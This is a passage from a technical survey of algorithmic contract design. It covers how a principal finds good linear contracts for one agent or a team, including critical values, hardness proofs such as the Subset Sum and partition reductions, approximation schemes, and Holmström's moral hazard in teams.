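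We number the actions from 1 for the cheapest to $n$ for the costliest and add up the numbers of the actions that the agent takes. Either kind of change raises this sum by at least 1. The sum is at most $1+2+\dots+n = n(n+1)/2$, so the agent's set changes at most that many times. In the example, the sum goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 6.

The argument assumes that at most two sets tie at a time and that no two actions cost the same. Dütting and colleagues showed that tiny random changes in the costs guarantee both conditions and never reduce the number of critical values.

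For 50 actions, there are at most 1,275 critical values. The search then needs at most 2,551 best responses, and the greedy method finds each one with at most 1,275 evaluations of $f$. A computer can easily handle the total of at most about 3.3 million evaluations. No general limit can be of a smaller order than $n^2$, because some gross substitutes functions have on the order of $n^2$ critical values.

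### Actions that help each other

Dütting and colleagues proved that when rewards are supermodular, the agent never drops an action as his share rises. In their proof, $S$ is his best response at one share, $T$ is his largest best response at a higher share, and $R$ is the set of actions in $S$ but not in $T$. At the lower share, adding $R$ to the actions common to $S$ and $T$ is worth its cost. Adding $R$ to $T$ raises the chance of success by at least as much, because $T$ contains those common actions, and the agent now receives a higher share of the gain. He therefore does at least as well with $R$ added to $T$. Since $T$ is already his largest best response, $R$ must be empty.

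As his share rises, the agent's set of actions can only grow, so there are at most $n$ critical values. Suppose the computer and the course from the table cost him 0.05 each. He would need a share of one half to do either one alone, but only $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$ to do both. At that share he goes from doing nothing to doing both, and the principal keeps 0.3. Finding his best response takes polynomial time by a standard method for minimizing submodular functions. The result also holds if costs are submodular, so that each extra action costs less the more he already does.

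In the lecture slides *Algorithmic Contract Design*, Feldman (2024) called gross substitutes a "frontier of tractability" for these contracts, as they are for markets and auctions. In 2025 Feldman and Liat Yashin extended this frontier with a polynomial-time algorithm for ultra functions, a class that contains gross substitutes and allows some actions to help each other. The greedy method works for this class if it continues through all $n$ actions and then picks the best set it found along the way. For instance, if the computer and the course each had a price of 0.15, adding the first would lose 0.05, but adding the second would gain 0.15.

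*Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (April 2026) covers all these cases with one geometric argument. As the share rises from 0 to 1, the prices $c_i/\alpha$ move along a straight line from infinity down to the costs. Boundaries divide the space of prices into regions where the shopper buys the same bundle, and a critical value occurs wherever the line crosses a boundary. The paper defines a class of functions called All Substitutes and Complements. When the price of one action rises, a shopper with such a function can always respond either by buying nothing new or by changing his choice for at most one other action. For these functions, the line crosses at most on the order of $n^2$ boundaries. The class contains gross substitutes, supermodular and ultra functions. Baldwin, Dütting, Feldman and Schlesinger conjecture that, under mild assumptions, no larger class has a polynomial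 limit on the number of critical values.

Besides a short list, the principal needs a fast way to find the agent's best response. The same paper gives one for cases where the changes that can occur at a boundary form a short, known list. The method starts at prices so high that the shopper buys nothing and lowers them to the target one at a time. Each of these $n$ steps changes his bundle at most once. This covers, for example, a workshop where any machine can replace any other, any operator can replace any other, and machines and operators need each other.

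### Submodular rewards

Both conditions can fail when rewards are submodular. Dütting and colleagues built a submodular function with $2^n - 1$ critical values, so every nonempty set is the agent's best response at some share.

The construction adds one action at a time. Suppose the agent already goes through $N$ sets as his share rises. The new action is much more valuable than all the old ones together, but it is so expensive that at low shares he ignores it and goes through the old sets. At some higher share he switches to the new action alone. The old actions add far less alongside it than they did before, so he needs a higher share to take them up again. As the share continues to rise, he goes through all the old sets a second time, now together with the new action. The number of critical values therefore grows from $N$ to $2N+1$ with each new action, giving 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. With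 three actions, he chooses {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} in that order, like counting in binary.

A long list of critical values does not prove that the problem is hard, since another method might find the best share without checking every value on it. The proof of NP-hardness uses functions with very few critical values. It converts a Subset Sum problem with target $Z$ into a contract problem. Each number $x_i$ becomes an action with reward $x_i$ and cost $x_i/Z^2$, and the total reward is capped at $Z$.

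Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and the target $Z$ is 10. The actions cost 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, and the reward is the sum of the chosen numbers, capped at 10. At a share of 0.01, the agent is indifferent between all sets that add up to less than 10. He breaks ties in the principal's favor, so he takes 3 and 6, and she keeps 99% of 9, or 8.91. At a share of 0.02, he is willing to take 5 and 6, which earn the capped reward of 10, and she keeps 9.8. Her best share is therefore 0.02. If some of the numbers had added up to exactly 10, he would have taken those at a share of 0.01, and she would have kept 9.9. In general, the best share is $1/Z^2$ if and only if some of the numbers add up to exactly $Z$. A fast algorithm for the best share would therefore also solve Subset Sum quickly.

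The hard part is predicting what the agent will do. The model assumes that he finds his best response, although no fast way to find it is known.

Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2023), in *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts*, studied a principal who can only use value queries. They showed that for submodular rewards, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any constant fraction of the best payoff unless P equals NP. For XOS rewards, none can guarantee an approximation factor much below $\sqrt n$.

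The submodular proof starts from functions for which a computer cannot quickly tell two situations apart. In one, a small set of actions makes success certain. In the other, only a much larger set comes close. All actions cost the same, so the principal can earn much more in the first situation. An algorithm might still choose a good share without revealing which situation it faces, because the principal's payoff from a given share is hard to compute. Ezra and colleagues therefore add one more action, which the agent takes only for a high payment. A good contract induces this action only in the second situation, so the situation can be identified from the size of the payment.

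### Hiding one good share among many

Dütting, Feldman, Gal-Tzur and Aviad Rubinstein proved that any algorithm that finds the exact optimal contract for submodular rewards needs exponentially many demand queries, as *Combinatorial Contract Design* reports. This holds even though demand queries remove the difficulty of predicting what the agent will do.

They proved the same for additive rewards when each extra action costs more the more the agent already does. For example, suppose the $n$ actions have rewards $1, 2, 4, \dots, 2^{n-1}$, so that the sets of actions have every whole-number reward from 0 to $2^n-1$. Suppose also that moving from the set with reward $t-1$ to the set with reward $t$ costs the agent $(t-1)/t$. He then takes the set with reward $t$ at a share of $(t-1)/t$, and the principal keeps $\tfrac1t \cdot t = 1$. Every critical value gives her the same payoff, as in the equal-revenue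 setting, but now there are exponentially many of them.

Lowering the cost of one secret set by a tiny amount lets the principal induce it with a slightly smaller share, so it becomes the only set that earns her more than 1. At any prices, only on the order of $n^2$ sets come close enough to the best for the change to matter, so each query tests only a small fraction of the exponentially many candidates.

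### Coming close to the best share

A principal who accepts a small loss does not need to find the secret set. In the example, she loses only a fraction of about $2^{-n}$ by choosing any other critical value.

The principal loses little by giving the agent a share slightly above the best one. Let $\delta = 1-\alpha$ be the fraction of the reward that she keeps. If $\delta$ is between $1-\varepsilon$ times its best value and the best value itself, the reward is at least as high as under the best contract, so she earns at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the best payoff. She therefore only needs to try $1-\varepsilon$, $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, $(1-\varepsilon)^3$ and so on for $\delta$. It is hard to know when to stop, because the best $\delta$ may be extremely small.

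In 2021, Dütting and colleagues solved this for any reward function by showing that the best $\delta$ is at least $2^{-k}$ if every reward and cost has at most $k$ binary digits after the point. With 30 digits and an error of 10%, the principal needs to know the agent's best response at 198 shares. Later work removed the dependence on the number of digits. For any reward function with additive costs, on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon$ value and demand queries are enough, so the method is an FPTAS when the principal can make demand queries.

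The later method locates the right scale from the cost of a single action, so it fails when the cost of a set has no clear relation to the costs of the actions in it. Deng, Li and Liu's *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (September 2026) uses rewards instead. Its method allows any costs, provided that rewards are subadditive.

They begin with $W$, the highest welfare the agent can create, which the principal learns from his best response when his share is 1. Earlier bounds on the loss from linear contracts allowed $W$ to be as many times her best payoff $P$ as the agent has choices, which here is $2^n$. Deng and colleagues proved that $W$ is at most $n$ times $P$ when rewards are subadditive.

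The reason is that the agent can start using a new action at most $n$ times. Let $a_i$ be the lowest share at which action $i$ appears in his best response. At any share, he uses only actions that have already appeared, so his reward is at most the sum of what they would give separately. The area under the curve of his reward from a share of 0 to 1 is $W$, and therefore

$$W \;\le\; \sum_i (1-a_i)\, f(\{i\}) .$$

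The set the agent takes at share $a_i$ contains action $i$, so its reward is at least $f(\{i\})$. Each term is then at most the principal's payoff at that share, which is at most $P$. There are at most $n$ terms, so $W \le nP$.

Let $v$ be the largest reward that any single action in the best contract's set would give on its own. The reward of the whole set lies between $v$ and $nv$. Since $\delta$ is the principal's payoff divided by the set's reward, the best $\delta$ lies between $W/(n^2v)$ and $W/v$. The principal doesn't know $v$, but it is one of $n$ numbers, so she tries them all. For each one, she starts at $W/v$, or at 1 if that is smaller, and repeatedly multiplies $\delta$ by $1-\varepsilon$ until she has covered the range. With 50 actions and an error of 10%, this takes about 3,800 best responses, and the number does not depend on how large the costs are or how close together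 the critical values are.

If the principal can only predict a set of actions that nets the agent up to $\tau$ less than his best response, her guarantee falls by at most a further $3\tau/\varepsilon$. But Deng and colleagues proved that an error of order $2^{-n}$ again requires exponentially many queries, because the principal must then find the secret set. They left open whether a similar method exists for arbitrary costs when rewards are not subadditive.

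### Actions taken one after another

An agent often sees the result of one action before he chooses the next. For example, a recruiter interviews a candidate and then either recommends someone or arranges another interview. In *Sequential Contracts*, Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2024) studied an agent who tries actions in any order, pays for each, stops when he likes, and hands in the best result.

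The agent's problem is known as Pandora's box, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s for independent results. Each action has a reservation value, the sure payment that would leave the agent indifferent between keeping the payment and trying that action. The agent tries the actions in decreasing order of reservation value and stops when the best result so far pays more than the next reservation value.

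Suppose filling a vacancy is worth 1 to an employer, who pays a recruiter a share $\alpha$ of that value. Each interview costs the recruiter 0.1. Candidate A proves suitable half the time and candidate B a quarter of the time. An action with cost $c$ and success probability $p$ has a reservation value of $\alpha - c/p$, and the recruiter takes it only if that value is at least 0. So he interviews A once his share reaches 0.2, and also interviews B, if A is unsuitable, once it reaches 0.4. The employer keeps 0.4 on average at a share of 0.2 and 0.375 at a share of 0.4, so she offers 0.2.

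With $m$ outcomes, each reservation value is a convex, piecewise linear function of the share, with at most $m$ pieces. Any two actions can therefore swap places in the agent's order only a limited number of times, so there are at most on the order of $n^2m$ critical values. The principal can compute them all and so find the best linear contract in polynomial time. She can also find the best contract of any shape in polynomial time if the number of outcomes is fixed.

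The method fails when the results are correlated, because the agent can then learn about some results from others. If candidate B is suitable only when A is not, a failed interview with A doubles B's chance to one half. The recruiter would then interview both at a share of 0.2, and the employer would keep 0.6. With many actions, such dependence makes it NP-hard to guarantee the principal any constant fraction of her best payoff, even if the project can only succeed or fail. Ezra and colleagues proved this with the same hard-to-distinguish functions they had used for submodular rewards, since the chance that at least one of several correlated attempts succeeds can be any function of that type.

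### An easy choice with a long list

The problem of scheduling meetings meets only one of the two conditions for a fast algorithm. The agent's best response is a matching, which pairs clients with slots so that no client or slot appears twice, and standard algorithms find the best matching quickly. But Dütting and colleagues showed that the number of critical values can grow faster than any polynomial. They did this by converting a problem about shortest routes through a network into this one. In that problem, the length of each link changes with a parameter, and researchers already knew that the shortest route can change very many times.

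Because demand queries are easy here, the principal can still get within any chosen error of her best payoff in polynomial time. She can also find the exact best share quickly if the cost of a meeting depends only on the client or only on the slot, since the problem then reduces to gross substitutes. For general costs, Dütting and colleagues found neither a fast exact algorithm nor a proof that none exists.

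Ezra and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that listing the critical values is the only known method for computing the optimal contract with one agent. A fast exact algorithm would have to avoid listing them. For now, the exact problem is easy when the ordered list of the agent's best responses is short and the principal can search it.

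## Paying a team for one shared outcome, 1982 to 2012

Team members who share a result are tempted to free ride, which is why the guarantee in Dai and Toikka's robust team contracts shrinks as the team grows. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) asked whether a team could divide its result so that no member is tempted to free ride.

### Why partners cannot share the whole result efficiently

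Suppose two partners jointly earn 1 for each unit of effort either makes, and an effort of $e$ costs the partner who makes it $e^2/2$. Their combined gain is largest when each makes an effort of 1, which produces 2 at a total cost of 1. If they split the proceeds equally, each keeps half of what his effort earns, so he stops at an effort of 1/2. Together they produce 1 at a cost of 0.25 and gain 0.75 instead of 1. Ten partners with equal shares would each make an effort of 0.1 and gain 0.95 in total instead of 5.

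Holmström proved that no other rule that divides exactly the whole output among the partners leads them all to make the efficient effort either. The proof is short when the sharing rule is smooth. A partner makes the efficient effort only if his pay rises by one unit for every extra unit he produces. With $n$ partners, total pay would then have to rise by $n$ units for every extra unit of output, but the partners have only one extra unit to share.

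In the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*, which complete Holmström's proof, Border (2004) points out that this argument leaves out pay rules with jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. The complete argument covers them. Suppose a partner slackens just enough to lower the result by a small amount $\varepsilon$. At the efficient effort, his last unit of output costs him exactly what it is worth, so slackening saves him about $\varepsilon$. To deter him, his pay must fall by at least that much. But the result shows only that someone slackened, so the same shortfall must reduce every partner's pay by about $\varepsilon$. With $n$ partners, total pay would have to fall by about $n\varepsilon$, but the team has only $\varepsilon$ less to share.

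In the example, a partner who cuts his effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.095. The rule would have to take at least 0.095 from each partner, or 0.19 in all, when the result has fallen by only 0.1. Fines do not help if the partners pay them to one another, because the total is still fixed.

### An outsider who breaks the budget

The proof no longer applies if someone outside the team can keep part of the money. Suppose an outsider pays each partner 0.8 if the result is at least 2 and nothing otherwise. If both make an effort of 1, each nets 0.3 after the cost of effort and the outsider keeps 0.4. A partner who works even slightly less loses the whole 0.8, so both keep their effort at 1. Border shows that such bonuses work whenever each exceeds the partner's cost of efficient effort and their total is less than the result.

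Holmström concluded that a principal is useful to a team because she can run a pay scheme that does not balance the budget. He expected firms whose owners and workers are partly different people to have an advantage over partnerships. Partners without an outsider could agree to destroy the proceeds whenever output fell short, but once it did, they would all rather share the money.

The bonus scheme also has weaknesses. If one partner does nothing, the other would need an effort of 2 to reach the target, at a cost of 2, so he does nothing as well. The outsider profits if the partners just miss the target. A result of 1.9 would leave her 1.9 instead of 0.4, so she would be willing to pay one partner to work slightly less.

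Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that a scheme of this kind does not generally achieve efficient effort when the partners are risk averse. But risk aversion makes it possible to do without the outsider. Under what he called a "massacre" contract, all partners but one are punished after a poor result, and the remaining partner collects the money. The budget balances, but a risk-averse partner values the gamble of being the winner or a loser at less than its average payoff. A poor result can therefore hurt the partners by more than the missing money. Rasmusen showed that this contract achieves efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other budget-balancing contract.

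### Agents who work or shirk

Holmström took the members of the team as given. In *Combinatorial Agency*, Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2006) asked whom the principal should hire. The paper began the algorithmic study of contracts for teams. Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues (2012), including the economist Eyal Winter, developed the economics further in a journal article of the same title.

In their model, each of $n$ agents either works, at a cost of $c_i$, or shirks, at no cost. The project succeeds with probability $f(S)$ when the agents in the set $S$ work. The principal sees only whether it succeeds, and limited liability applies. Success is worth 1 to her and failure is worth 0. She offers agent $i$ a share $\alpha_i$ of the reward.

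An agent's best choice now depends on what the others do. The model assumes that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by deviating alone, and that the principal can suggest which one if there are several. If the others in $S$ work, agent $i$ nets $\alpha_i f(S) - c_i$ by working and $\alpha_i f(S\setminus\{i\})$ by shirking, where $S\setminus\{i\}$ is the team without him. He works if

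$$\alpha_i \;\ge\; \frac{c_i}{f(S) - f(S\setminus\{i\})} .$$

The smallest share that keeps him working is therefore his cost divided by his marginal contribution. The principal gives each member of $S$ this share and everyone else nothing, so her payoff from the team is

$$g(S) = \left(1 - \sum_{i\in S} \frac{c_i}{f(S) - f(S\setminus\{i\})}\right) f(S) .$$

At this share, a worker nets $\alpha_i f(S\setminus\{i\})$ in expectation, which is what he would get by shirking while the others worked. His expected pay exceeds his cost whenever the rest of the team could succeed without him, and the principal has to pay him more as their chance of doing so rises.

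### Two small teams

*Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the formula with two agents who each have a cost of 0.25. The project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one of them works and 0.75 if both do.

If the principal hires one agent, the agent's marginal contribution is 0.5. He needs a share of $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, and the principal keeps $0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.25$. If she hires both, each adds only 0.25 to what the other achieves alone, so each needs a share of $0.25/0.25 = 1$, twice what the first agent needed for the same work. She would have to pay out twice the reward, and her payoff would be $(1-2)\cdot 0.75 = -0.75$.

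The other example uses the three actions from the previous section, which raise the chance of success by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. A single agent who could take all three took the first two at a share of one half, and the principal kept 0.25. Suppose instead that each action belongs to a different agent. Because the contributions add up, each agent's marginal contribution is the same in every team, and the shares the agents need in order to act are always 1/3, 1/2 and 4/5.

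| Team | Chance of success | Total share | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4/5 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 5/6 | 0.083 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 17/15 | −0.107 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 | 13/10 | −0.21 |
| All three | 1 | 49/30 | −0.633 |

The best team is agent 1 alone, and the principal's best payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.2. A single agent who receives half the reward has that same incentive for every action he might take. Separate agents each need their own share, so the principal pays 1/3 plus 1/2 of the reward for the same two actions. When contributions are additive, a team can therefore never earn her more than one agent who could do all the work.

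### Many teams and no list to walk along

The principal can calculate $g(S)$ for any one team with at most $n+1$ value queries to $f$, one for the whole team and one for the team without each member in turn. But she has $2^n$ teams to compare.

With one agent, the principal also faced $2^n$ sets of actions, but most of them never appeared on the ordered list of his best responses. In the example, the single agent never takes action 3 alone, whatever his share, but with separate agents the principal can get agent 3 alone to work by offering him 4/5 and the others nothing. Whenever every member of a team makes a difference, some contract gets exactly that team to work, so she cannot rule out such teams in advance by predicting what the agents would choose.

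The principal also cannot rank the agents by how productive they are. Suppose agents A, B and C each have a cost of 0.02, and the chances of success are as follows.

| Team | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

A adds more than B both alone and alongside C, yet the principal's best team is B and C, which earns her 0.52, compared with 0.515 from A and C. C adds 0.2 when he joins B but only 0.16 when he joins A, so he needs a larger share when he works with A. The 2012 paper by Babaioff and colleagues proves that, under stronger conditions, the principal never hires agent j without agent i. The conditions are that agents have equal costs, and that i always adds more than j and also leaves his colleagues with larger marginal contributions.

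The best teams form an ordered list if one varies the value of success instead of the share. Let success be worth $v$, and let $Q(S)$ be the average amount the principal must pay the team $S$. She then earns $v f(S) - Q(S)$ on average, which is a straight line in $v$ whose slope $f(S)$ is the team's chance of success. As $v$ rises, her best team changes to ones with a higher chance of success, just as a single agent's best response does as his share rises. But a demand query does not find her best team, because it uses a fixed price for each member, while what a member costs her depends on who else is on the team. In general, she has no quick way to find the next team on the list.

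### When all must succeed and when one is enough

Babaioff and colleagues worked out this list for projects made of separate tasks, one for each agent. Suppose an agent succeeds at his task with probability 3/4 if he works and 1/4 if he shirks, and working costs him 1. The project may need every task to succeed, as when two people each write half of a program, or only one, as when two people look for the same missing file. The table shows both cases for two agents. The bonus is the amount each agent receives if the project succeeds.

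| Agents who work | All must succeed: chance | Bonus each | Principal's payoff | One is enough: chance | Bonus each | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/16 | none | $v/16$ | 7/16 | none | $7v/16$ |
| One | 3/16 | 8 | $3v/16 - 3/2$ | 13/16 | 8/3 | $13v/16 - 13/6$ |
| Both | 9/16 | 8/3 | $9v/16 - 3$ | 15/16 | 8 | $15v/16 - 15$ |

If both tasks must succeed, the principal hires nobody while $v$ is below 6 and both agents once it is above 6. Each agent who works triples the team's chance of success, so his marginal contribution is always two thirds of that chance, and his average pay is 1.5 whatever the size of the team. The first agent raises the chance of success by 2/16 and the second by 6/16, so whenever the first is worth hiring, the second is too. With any number of identical agents, the principal still switches directly from hiring nobody to hiring everyone.

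If one agent's success is enough, the principal adds agents one at a time as $v$ rises. She hires the first when $v$ reaches about 5.8, but the second only when it reaches about 103. If she could see effort, she would pay each agent his cost of 1 and hire the second when $v$ reaches 8. Hidden effort makes the second agent so expensive because each agent can then rely on the other, so the first agent's bonus must triple.

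Projects between these extremes mix both patterns. Babaioff and colleagues simulated a project that needed a majority of its five tasks to succeed, and found that the principal hired up to three agents at once and then added the others one at a time. They conjectured that all majority projects behave this way.

They also measured how much a principal loses because she cannot see effort. Their price of unobservability is the largest ratio, over all values of $v$, between her payoff when she sees effort and her payoff when she does not. In the project where both tasks must succeed, it is reached at $v = 6$. There she would earn 11/8 if she could see effort and earns 3/8 if she cannot, a ratio of 11/3. For $n$ agents who succeed with probability $1-\gamma$ if they work and $\gamma$ if they shirk, it is

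$$\left(\frac1\gamma - 1\right)^{n-1} + 1 - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which with $\gamma = 1/4$ comes to about 82 for five agents. When agents are substitutes, in the sense that each adds less the more others work, the ratio is at most proportional to the number of agents. Monitoring effort is therefore most valuable to a principal whose agents depend on one another.

These results assume that the agents settle on the equilibrium the principal prefers. If both tasks must succeed and each agent has a bonus of 8/3, both working is an equilibrium, but so is both shirking, because a lone worker adds only 1/8 to the chance of success. In a 2004 paper, Winter had required that both agents working be the only equilibrium. To ensure this, the principal has to offer one agent slightly more than 8, so that he works whatever his colleague does, and the other slightly more than 8/3. Two identical agents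 receive very different pay, and $v$ must reach about 12 instead of 6 before she hires them.

### Teams that no short search can find

When the agents are identical, the principal only has to choose how many to hire. The 2006 paper showed that the choice is much harder in general by constructing projects for which exponentially many teams are each best at some value of $v$.

The construction assigns each of many chosen teams its own number $\varepsilon$ between 0.17 and 0.2. The team succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$, or $\tfrac12 - 2\varepsilon$ if one member shirks, so each member's marginal contribution is $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the team more likely to succeed but more expensive. Suppose all costs are 1, agents 1, 2 and 3 have $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and agents 3, 4 and 5 have $\varepsilon = 0.18$. If success is worth $v$ to the principal, she earns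 $0.3(v - 15)$ from the first team and about $0.32(v - 16.7)$ from the second. Once $v$ exceeds about 41.7, she switches to the second team, replacing two of her three agents.

Any two chosen teams of the same size must differ in at least two members. Otherwise, removing one agent from each could leave the same group, and that group would need two different chances of success. Babaioff and colleagues found on the order of $2^n/n^{1.5}$ such teams using error-correcting codes, which are lists of messages that differ in several places.

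An algorithm that uses value queries can detect a team's $\varepsilon$ only by querying that team or the team with one member missing. Finding the best team for a given $v$ can therefore take exponentially many value queries. If the input lists all $2^n$ values of $f$, checking every team takes time polynomial in the length of the input, but that length is exponential in $n$.

### Projects shaped like networks

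Many projects can be described briefly even though the number of possible teams grows exponentially with the number of agents. Babaioff and colleagues studied a project in which a message must travel through a network from a source to a destination. Each agent controls one link and can work to make it more reliable, and the project succeeds if some unbroken path of links carries the message.

They proved that choosing the best team is #P-hard for such projects. An algorithm for a #P-hard problem could be used to count the solutions of any problem in NP, not just decide whether one exists, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP. Calculating the chance that a message gets through a network is known to be #P-hard, and the proof shows that an algorithm for choosing the best team could be used to calculate this chance.

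Let $F$ be the chance that the message gets through when everyone works. Add one last link that every message must cross, and let its owner make it hold with probability 0.55 if he works, at a cost of 1, and 0.45 if he shirks. Hiring him raises the chance of success by $0.1F$, so his bonus has to be $1/(0.1F)$. He receives it with probability $0.55F$, so his average pay is 5.5 whatever $F$ is. The other agents' average pay stays the same, because the extra link scales their marginal contributions and the chance of success equally. The principal therefore starts to hire him when $0.1Fv = 5.5$. If an algorithm for the best team first includes him at $v = 110$, then $F = 0.5$. Babaioff and colleagues choose the reliability of the extra link so that the principal hires everyone else first.

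This proof relies on networks whose chance of success is hard to calculate. That chance is easy to calculate for series-parallel networks, which consist only of links placed one after another or side by side. Babaioff and colleagues conjectured that the best team would also be easy to find for these networks.

Even if the agents differ, the conjecture holds when all the links are in series, so that every agent must succeed. As in the two-agent example, each worker's average pay is then a fixed sum that doesn't depend on the team, so the principal faces the same problem as a single agent whose actions help each other. As $v$ rises, she may add agents but never drops one, so her list has at most $n+1$ teams and she can find it quickly.

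Emek and Feldman (2012) proved that finding the best team is NP-hard when one agent's success is enough for the whole project to succeed and the agents differ. Their paper, *Computing optimal contracts in combinatorial agencies*, first appeared in 2007 as *Computing an Optimal Contract in Simple Technologies*.

The share formula suggests why. When one success is enough, the project fails only if every agent fails, so the chance of failure, $1 - f(S)$, is a product with one factor for each agent. If shirking makes agent $i$ $k_i$ times as likely to fail as working does, his marginal contribution is $(k_i - 1)(1-f(S))$. With $w_i = c_i/(k_i-1)$, the principal earns

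$$f(S)\left(v - \frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i}{1-f(S)}\right).$$

Each agent thus has two numbers, the factor $k_i$ by which he reduces the chance of failure and his weight $w_i$. The principal wants a team whose factors have a large product and whose weights have a small sum. A similar trade-off arises in the knapsack problem, where one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. That problem is also NP-hard.

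Like the knapsack problem, this case has an FPTAS, which Emek and Feldman found. Their result for series-parallel networks in general is weaker. The algorithm comes within any chosen error of the optimum on all but a small fraction of the relevant instances, and it reports failure on the rest.

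## Choosing which agents to hire, 2023 to 2026

Babaioff and colleagues studied projects made up of separate tasks, one for each agent. In a 2023 conference paper on multi-agent contracts, Dütting and colleagues allowed any reward function $f$ and asked how close a fast algorithm can come to the best team. The rest of the model is the same, so each team member still needs a share equal to his cost divided by his marginal contribution.

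### Hard even when contributions add up

With an additive reward function, agent $i$ adds $v_i$ to any team's chance of success, so he needs the same share, $c_i/v_i$, whichever team he joins. Finding the best team is still NP-hard.

The proof uses agents whose costs are the squares of their contributions. Suppose the contributions $v_i$ add up to 1 and agent $i$ has a cost of $v_i^2$. He needs a share of $v_i^2/v_i = v_i$. A team whose contributions add up to $x$ therefore succeeds with probability $x$ and needs a total share of $x$, which leaves the principal

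$$x(1-x).$$

This is largest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 1/4, so the principal can earn 1/4 if and only if some team's contributions add up to exactly 1/2. Deciding whether such a team exists is the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Dividing each number by the total of the list turns it into a contribution. The partition problem is NP-hard, so finding the best team is too.

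If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7, the agents contribute 3/15, 5/15 and 7/15. The total is odd, so no team contributes exactly one half. Agent 3 alone contributes 7/15, and agents 1 and 2 together contribute 8/15. Either team earns the principal $\tfrac{7}{15}\cdot\tfrac{8}{15} = 56/225$, or about 0.249, and no team earns more. If the numbers were 3, 5 and 8, agents 1 and 2 together would contribute exactly as much as agent 3, and the principal would earn 1/4 from either team.

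The problem is easy if a single agent controls the same three actions. He takes action $i$ once his share reaches $v_i$, so the principal only has to compare three shares. She earns 0.16 with a share of 3/15, 0.356 with 5/15, and 0.533 with 7/15, at which he takes all three actions. Three separate agents would need shares of 3/15, 5/15 and 7/15 to take the same actions, and these add up to the whole reward.

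### Rounding the contributions

The proof depends on tiny differences in payoff. A team whose total contribution differs from one half by $d$ gives the principal a payoff of $1/4 - d^2$, so a difference of 0.01 lowers it by 0.0001. If she accepts a small loss, she can find a good team quickly for any additive rewards and costs.

For each total contribution, she wants the team that reaches it for the smallest total share. She can find these teams by considering the agents one at a time. Let $A_j(x)$ be the smallest total share for which some team chosen from the first $j$ agents contributes at least $x$. That team either includes agent $j$ or does not, so

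$$A_j(x) = \min\left\{A_{j-1}(x),\; A_{j-1}(x - v_j) + \frac{c_j}{v_j}\right\}.$$

After the last agent, she picks the $x$ with the highest payoff, $(1 - A_n(x))\,x$. But $x$ can take too many values, since 50 agents may have $2^{50}$ different totals.

Dütting and colleagues reduce the number of totals by rounding. Let $b$ be the largest contribution of any member of the best team. The principal doesn't know $b$, but it is one of the $n$ agents' contributions, so she tries them all. For an error of $\varepsilon$, she rounds every contribution down to a multiple of $\varepsilon b/n$. This lowers the best team's total by at most $\varepsilon b$. The team's reward is at least $b$, so the loss is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that reward. The shares stay the same, so her payoff falls by at most the same fraction.

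With 50 agents, 50 guesses and an error of 10%, the principal needs at most about 25,000 totals for each combination of agent and guess, or 62.5 million entries in all. The number of entries is of order $n^4/\varepsilon$, so the method is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS).

### Pricing agents by the square root of their cost

This method needs a fixed share for each agent, but with submodular rewards an agent adds less to a larger team, so the share he needs depends on who else is on it. Dütting and colleagues found an algorithm that still guarantees the principal a constant fraction of her best payoff. It uses demand queries, whose prices serve only to select agents and are never paid.

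1. Compute the payoff from hiring each agent alone, and keep the best one as a candidate.
2. Set aside every agent who would need more than half of the reward even if he worked alone.
3. Guess $F$, the reward that the remaining members of the best team would produce together. Try several guesses, each larger than the last by a fixed factor.
4. For each guess, give agent $i$ the price $\tfrac12\sqrt{c_i F}$ and make a demand query.
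5. Remove members from the returned set one at a time until its reward falls to a small fraction of $F$, and keep the result as a candidate.
6. Hire the candidate team with the highest payoff.

With 100 agents and guesses that rise by 10%, the principal needs only 57 guesses.

The second step costs her little. Under submodular rewards an agent adds at most as much to a team as he produces alone, so he needs at least as large a share in the team. Two agents who would each need more than half of the reward if hired alone therefore cannot both belong to a profitable team. The best team has at most one such agent, and the principal earns at most $F$ plus what she could earn from him alone. So either hiring a single agent is good enough, or she needs a team of the remaining agents that earns a constant fraction of $F$.

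The square root comes from a limit on the costs of the best team. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of member $i$ and $m_i$ his marginal contribution, so that $c_i = \alpha_i m_i$. For the members who remain after the second step, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_i \sqrt{c_i} = \sum_i \sqrt{\alpha_i}\sqrt{m_i} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_i \alpha_i}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i} \;\le\; \sqrt F .$$

The last step holds because the shares in a profitable team add up to at most 1 and, when agents are substitutes, their marginal contributions add up to at most the team's reward. The total price of these members is $\tfrac12\sqrt F$ times the sum on the left, so it is at most $F/2$. Their reward minus their price is at least $F/2$. The demand query returns a set that maximizes reward minus price, so the reward of that set is also at least $F/2$.

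That set may be too expensive to hire. Each of its members adds at least his price, or the shopper would drop him. His share is therefore at most

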